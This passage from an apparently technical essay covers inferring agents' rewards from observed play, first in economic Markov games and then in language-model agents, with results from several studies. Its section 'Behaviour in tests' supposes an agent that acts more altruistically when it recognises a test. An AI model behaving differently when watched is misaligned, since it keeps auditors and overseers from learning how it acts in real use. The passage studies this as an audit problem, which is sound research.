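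If the observer records the signal, they can split the rounds by signal and apply the inversion to each group, which recovers both payoff differences. The signal then provides an exclusion restriction. A log of the agents' messages could serve the same purpose if the messages don't affect rewards directly and the log contains everything the agents told each other.

The observer also needs to know which agents learned others' choices before making their own. In the party example with λ = 1, the first guest gains 2 from going if a second guest goes and nothing otherwise. The second guest decides before the first, goes half the time, and tells the first guest the decision. The first guest then goes 88% of the time when the second is going and 50% of the time when the second is not, or 69% overall.

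| What the observer assumes | What the observer infers |
|---|---|
| The guests decide independently | The first guest gains 0.80 on average from going (the true average is 1) |
| The first guest hears the second's decision | The first guest gains 2 in company and 0 alone |
| The second guest hears the first's decision | The second guest gains 0.57 in company and loses 1.43 alone |

All three rows use the same attendance record. A test on that record would reject independence. But the last two assumptions fit the record equally well and lead to different conclusions about which guest cares about company.

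When the observer doesn't know what the agents know, the remaining option is to keep every reward that fits the observed play under some possible information. *Estimating Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure* (Koh, 2022) shows how to do this for Markov games. The observer specifies only the minimum each player knows, such as its own shocks, and allows for any additional signals.

Searching through every possible set of signals would be hopeless, so Koh uses an equivalent condition. Imagine a mediator who sees the state and all the shocks, and privately recommends an action to each player. Let σ(a,b|s,ε) be the probability of recommending a to player i and b to the others when the shocks are ε. Let ψ(ε|s) be the probability of those shocks, and let v_i(s,a,b,ε_i) be player i's payoff now plus its discounted future value. The recommendations form a Markov correlated equilibrium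 if following them is always at least as good as switching to another action a':

Σ_ε_-i Σ_b ψ(ε|s) σ(a,b|s,ε) [v_i(s,a,b,ε_i) − v_i(s,a',b,ε_i)] ≥ 0

for every state, own shock, recommended action a and alternative a'. Koh proves that the behaviour these equilibria can produce is exactly the behaviour that ordinary Markov-perfect equilibria can produce when players have at least the specified information. A reward is therefore possible if and only if some mediator of this kind could have generated the observed joint frequencies.

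The resulting range of rewards can be very wide. In Koh's first simulation, two firms decide whether to be active in a market, and each sees only its own shock. A rival's presence lowers a firm's profit by 1.4. An observer who knew the exact choice probabilities, but not what the firms could see, could conclude only that the effect lies between a loss of 7.4 and a gain of 5.1, and so could not tell whether the firms were competitors. The range is this wide even though the observer is assumed to know the shock distribution, the discount factor and all but four parameters of the profit function.

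Exclusion restrictions narrow the range. In a second simulation, each firm has a fixed characteristic that affects its own profit but not its rival's. The table compares a small difference between firms (−0.5 or 0.5) with a larger one (−1 or 1).

| Part of profit | True value | Range, small difference | Range, larger difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit when alone | 1.2 | −1.91 to 3.37 | 0.73 to 2.31 |
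| Effect of a rival | −0.8 | −4.10 to 3.49 | −2.15 to −0.34 |
| Effect of having to enter | −0.5 | −0.77 to 0.17 | −0.75 to −0.09 |

With the larger difference, the observer can be sure that competition lowers profit, whatever the firms know about each other. These ranges do not account for sampling error, and Koh leaves confidence sets to future work.

The method still assumes that the data come from a single equilibrium. In a one-shot game this assumption would not be restrictive, because a mixture of correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. The mediator could choose at random which one to recommend from. In a Markov game, the value of each future state depends on which equilibrium the players will follow there, so a mixture of two equilibria may not be an equilibrium. An observer who suspects both hidden signals and several equilibria must therefore first check whether the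 markets are similar enough to pool their data.

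## Inferring the goals of interacting AI agents

Economists have to study existing markets, where they can only partly observe payoffs and information. Someone testing AI agents can design the game, which avoids several of these problems. But agents built on language models do not randomise quite as logit QRE assumes, and their behaviour can depend on details unrelated to payoffs.

### A weight on another agent's payoff

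Suppose an agent makes a one-off choice about whether to help another agent. Helping costs it c points and gives the other g points. The tester sets c and g, but doesn't know the weight α that the agent puts on the other's points relative to its own. The agent's log-odds of helping are

(−c + αg)/λ.

When helping loses the agent 1 point and gains the other agent 3, the agent helps 62% of the time, so its log-odds of helping are 0.5. When helping loses it 2 points and still gains the other agent 3, it helps 38% of the time, so its log-odds are −0.5. Losing one more point lowers the log-odds by 1, so λ = 1. The first case then gives −1 + 3α = 0.5, so α = 0.5.

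An agent's play alone does not determine the scale of its reward, but here the tester knows the size of one part, the penalty in points. The tester can therefore measure λ in points from the agent's response to that penalty.

This calculation assumes that the agent values its own points. If the agent ignored them, losing points would not affect its choices and the calculation would not work. The assumption may not hold when rewards are hypothetical. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), for example, described dollar prizes to six language models but made no payments.

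The two choices also can't show whether the agent cares how much the other receives, because the other receives 3 both times. An agent with α = 0 that gains 1.5 from the act of helping would behave identically. A third choice, in which the agent can give up 2 so that the other receives 6, would distinguish the two. The agent with α = 0.5 would help 73% of the time, while the agent with α = 0 would help 38% of the time.

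With 100 repetitions of each of the first two choices, the standard error is about 0.05 for α and about 0.29 for 1/λ, so the tester learns the agent's relative priorities more precisely than its noise level.

Suppose the tester assumes that an agent's reward in a Markov game is its own known payoff plus α times the other agent's. This replaces MAB unknown rewards with one unknown weight. Given the observed policies and γ, the log-odds equations are linear in α and λ, so two independent equations are enough to find both. If the agent also cares about something else, such as equality or keeping promises, the estimate of α will partly reflect that.

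### What studies of language models have found

The evidence is recent and limited. None of the studies below recovers unrestricted rewards for several language models from their joint play in a Markov game.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) is the closest match to the helping example. It studies Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games of one to five rounds. In one game, players could contribute to a public good; in another, they could contribute to avert a probable loss; in the third, they harvested a shared resource. Each model played with a scripted partner whose rule was disclosed in the prompt.

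Abels and colleagues inferred each model's reward weights on its own payoff, its partner's payoff, equality and an environmental outcome. They fixed the scale by making the absolute values of the weights sum to one. They also estimated the noise in the model's choices, along with discounting, short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat actions and random lapses. Their choice rule is logit, but their action values assume error-free future choices and so omit the entropy bonus in the soft value.

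They used 500 scenarios per game and repeated 100 of them ten times. In most runs, they told the model what to value by putting one of 24 profiles in the prompt. The table compares some of these instructions with the average weights inferred from play. "Partner's share" is the fraction of the weight on money that is on the partner's payoff, so a share of 0.5 corresponds to α = 1.

| Weight | Instructed | Inferred from play |
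|---|---|---|
| Partner's share, all games | 0 | 0.052 |
| Partner's share, all games | 1 | 0.929 |
| Money, all games | 0.333 | 0.471 |
| Money, all games | 0.5 | 0.484 |
| Environment, public good | 1 | 0.879 |
| Environment, averting a loss | 1 | 0.985 |
| Environment, shared resource | 1 | 0.423 |

The method distinguished extreme instructions well but hardly separated the two intermediate weights on money. The instruction to care only about the environment also produced very different estimates in different games. This could mean that the models' priorities changed, or that the assumed utility function described their behaviour poorly in the resource game.

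Without instructions, all three models appeared to put almost no weight on their partner's payoff in the games, but in a separate set of simple choice tasks they weighted it about as much as their own. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did in the simple task of dividing money with another player.

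Even so, the inferred parameters had some predictive value. When Abels and colleagues fitted their model in one game and applied it to another, it usually predicted the agent's choices at least as accurately as assuming that the agent followed its instructions perfectly.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports that the fitted weight on a partner's payoff averaged 0.34 for 764 people and 0.21 for 800 agents built on Llama-3.3-70B. The agents had personas that described their attitude to risk. The weight averaged 0.31 in pairs of two risk-seeking agents but 0.00 when a risk-seeking agent met a neutral one, so instructions about risk also changed the agents' apparent concern for others.

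Fits of logit QRE itself have been less successful. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) analysed 1,855 games played by seven LLMs. In a bluffing game, they estimated temperatures between 0.90 and 1.89 for the five LLMs with usable data. But their payoff formula did not match the game the LLMs had played, so the fit lost the advantage of known payoffs. A model that assumed a constant bluffing rate for each LLM predicted new choices at least as well as QRE did.

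In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated in about 90% of valid decisions, yet the estimated temperatures were above 500. The formula they used almost always favoured defection and gave no weight to the partner's payoff, so it could explain steady cooperation only as noise.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the helping example, cooperating with a cooperator lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by 3. An agent with α above 2/3 would prefer to cooperate even in a single round, but an agent with α = 0 might also cooperate if it expected its partner to return the favour later. To tell these motives apart, a tester would have to vary the payoffs and how the partner responds to past cooperation.

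### Designing a more informative test

A tester can repeat the same state as often as the budget allows by starting a fresh conversation each time, which an economist with a fixed set of market records cannot do. Foster collected 40 replies to each version of a prompt from the models he ran himself.

A tester can also script the other agents with widely different policies, rather than rely on their behaviour to vary enough on its own. If the tester tells the agent what the script is, and the agent understands and believes it, the tester is less likely to mistake the agent's wrong beliefs about the others for a preference.

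Scripted opponents can coordinate, which players in a logit QRE cannot do. Suppose an agent gains an extra w from an action only if two partners both help. The tester uses one shared random draw to make each partner help half the time. In one condition, either both partners help or neither does, and in the other, exactly one helps. The chance that both help changes from 50% to zero, so the agent's log-odds of taking the action change by 0.5w/λ, even though each partner helps equally often in both conditions. Liu and Lin prove a limit on how much similar opponent policies can reveal about joint effects, but it does not apply here because it relies on opponents choosing independently.

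Finally, the tester can change the transition law, for example by making a shared resource recover faster. As shown earlier, this helps remove the ambiguity due to shaping when the reward is otherwise unrestricted.

These comparisons all assume that the agent's reward stays the same across environments. Using the same copy of a model does not guarantee this, as the different results in games and simple choice tasks suggest. The tester should therefore change one feature at a time and keep the rest of the prompt fixed.

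### Sampling temperature is not λ

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible token a score z and draws one with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the sampling temperature. If the answer is a single token, the log-odds of answering A rather than B are

(z_A − z_B)/T.

This resembles the logit rule, but the scores need not be action values. Even if the difference between two actions' scores is k times the difference in their values, the tester may know T but not k, and so can't compute the behavioural temperature λ = T/k.

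In the helping example, suppose the agent answers with a single token and the tester doubles the sampling temperature T. The log-odds halve, from 0.5 and −0.5 to 0.25 and −0.25. The tester would now infer λ = 2, but would still infer α = 0.5. A change in sampling temperature can therefore alter the apparent noise without changing the inferred relative priorities.

If the model reasons before answering, the sampling temperature T affects every token of its reasoning, and the relationship is no longer this simple. Foster asked models to choose between two actions with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 each gave 3,840 replies after reasoning at T = 1 and chose the more likely action every time, so there was almost no randomness in their choices.

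Such an agent needs a different test. If it always helps when it loses 1 and the other gains 3, but never when it loses 2 for the same gain, its α lies between 1/3 and 2/3. The tester can narrow this range by finding the loss at which the agent stops helping. A switch at 1.5 would give α = 0.5. This method requires the tester to know the payoffs, but it doesn't require noise.

Access to tools can also change how an agent randomises. Foster had the models play a game where one player gains from matching the other's action. All the models responded strongly when he raised their own prize for matching on one action, as logit players would. But when he let them use a random number generator, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna almost stopped responding to the size of that prize. An estimate of λ therefore describes a model together with its prompt, settings and tools.

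### Copies of the same model

Even without communicating, copies of one model may not choose independently, because they may respond in the same way to irrelevant details.

When the two ways of matching in Foster's game had the same payoff, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies it gave after reasoning. It appeared to mix evenly across prompts that listed the actions in different orders, but each choice was predictable from the order. In a matching game, two copies that behaved this way and always saw the same order as each other would match every time, while two players who mixed evenly and independently would match half the time.

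Including the order in the state explains this correlation, but it shows that the copies are following the order rather than responding to rewards. A tester should therefore vary the order separately for each copy and analyse the results for each version of the prompt before pooling them.

Repeated choices within one conversation may not be independent either. When Foster asked six models for an even mix of actions and showed them their previous choices, five of them switched actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions.

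Two copies of the same agent may also each reason that the other will probably make the same decision. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) cites work by Meulemans and colleagues in which agents cooperated with similar agents in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for this reason.

A selfish agent can look altruistic if it plays against a copy of itself and expects the copy to make the same choice. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. With α = 0 and λ = 1, such an agent compares 3 with 1, so it cooperates 88% of the time. An observer who knows that λ = 1 but assumes the agent treats the copy's choice as independent would infer α = 1.24. Replacing the copy with a scripted partner, and telling the agent, would help reveal the mistake.

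*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) proposes an equilibrium that allows correlated play in strategic interactions between people and AI. Such a model may fit joint behaviour better, but the tester needs to know what caused the correlation before using the model to infer rewards.

Communication is another source of correlation. Pechon-Elkins and Chun let agents exchange messages before each round of the prisoner's dilemma, but calculated each agent's expectations from past moves alone. If an agent cooperated because it believed a promise, the calculation would leave out that reason. A tester can compare play with and without the message channel, and include the messages in the state when agents can talk.

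### Behaviour in tests

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in use. Suppose its α is 0.5 when it thinks someone is testing it and zero otherwise. If it recognises every test, the tester can infer only the 0.5, however many choices they record. Foster's prompts told the models that they were taking part in a decision-making study, so his results describe how models behave when told they are being studied.

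Changing how a game is worded can change an agent's behavior even when the incentives stay the same. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described their bluffing game in three ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed in 58% to 59% of the cases they compared under every description. GPT-4o-mini bluffed in 8% under the original description and in 65% to 67% under the other two. An observer who modeled GPT-4o-mini's behavior as a logit choice between bluffing and honesty would attribute the change to an extra reward for bluffing worth about three times the temperature. The new wording also made the range of legal bluffs more prominent, so the experiment does not show which part of the description caused the change.

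A tester can look for differences between tests and normal use by predicting how the agent will behave in real tasks and comparing the predictions with records of those tasks. The situations compared must have similar payoffs, information and partners. Agreement would support the inferred reward in those situations, but the agent could still behave differently in others.

### Inferred rewards, training rewards and internal goals

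An inferred reward is one that would make the observed behaviour a logit response under the assumed model. The training reward is the score that developers used to adjust the agent's behaviour. The two can differ because training may not produce an agent that maximises that score, especially in situations unlike those in training. Even if an agent maximised its training reward with logit noise, its play under one transition law would determine an unrestricted reward at best up to shaping and scale.

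An inferred reward also need not describe how an agent makes decisions internally. Ferraz and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen2.5, one before and one after training to follow instructions, in 144 games with two actions per player. The versions made the same choice in 555 of 576 cases. Assuming they treated the opponent's two actions as equally likely, both had a temperature of about 0.5 on a payoff scale from 1 to 4. An observer would therefore infer almost the same reward for both.

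Ferraz and colleagues then examined the models' internal activations and, in both versions, found a signal of which action the payoffs favoured. The stronger this signal was in the instruction-trained version, the more often that version chose the action game theory prescribed, even after the researchers controlled for the actual payoffs. They found no reliable link in the earlier version. When they artificially strengthened the signal in games where one action was always better, both versions shifted towards that action, but the effect was about four times as large in the instruction-trained one.

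These results show that two models can behave almost identically in a set of games and still process the payoffs differently. An intervention that changes their internal processing could therefore affect the two models differently, and a tester could not have foreseen this from their play. The results don't show that either model had an internal goal in the everyday sense.

### Using inferred rewards in audits

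An auditor can infer an agent's rewards to test whether it acts on its instructions when they conflict with its own payoff. Simple choice tasks would have made the uninstructed models in Abels and colleagues' experiments look much less selfish than they were in the games. The low environmental weight in the resource game would also give an auditor a reason to investigate. The method needs only behaviour, so it works even when developers keep a model's internal workings private.

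The main argument against relying on inferred rewards is that an audit usually has to predict behaviour in new conditions, where those rewards are least reliable. A single observed equilibrium can fit very different games, as Freihaut and Ramponi showed with the stag hunt. More varied tests narrow the possibilities only if the agent's reward stays the same across them, and evidence from language models gives reason to doubt that it does.

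Errors in the records can also be mistaken for evidence of goals. The first version of the study by Pechon-Elkins and Chun credited the model Kimi K2 with well-timed strategic defection. They withdrew the claim after finding that the model had run out of tokens before answering in 78% of its prisoner's dilemma decisions, and that their software had recorded each empty answer as a defection.

Inferred rewards seem better suited to finding problems than to certifying that an agent is safe. If an agent instructed to value another player's payoff as much as its own refuses to give up 1 point so that the other player gains 3, the auditor has found a conflict with those instructions without needing a full account of the agent's goals. If the agent passes, the auditor can report how it traded off payoffs under the tested prompts, tools and partners. A claim about its wider goals needs more support,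 starting with evidence that the inferred reward predicts play in games not used to estimate it, and does so better than assuming that the agent takes each action at a fixed rate.
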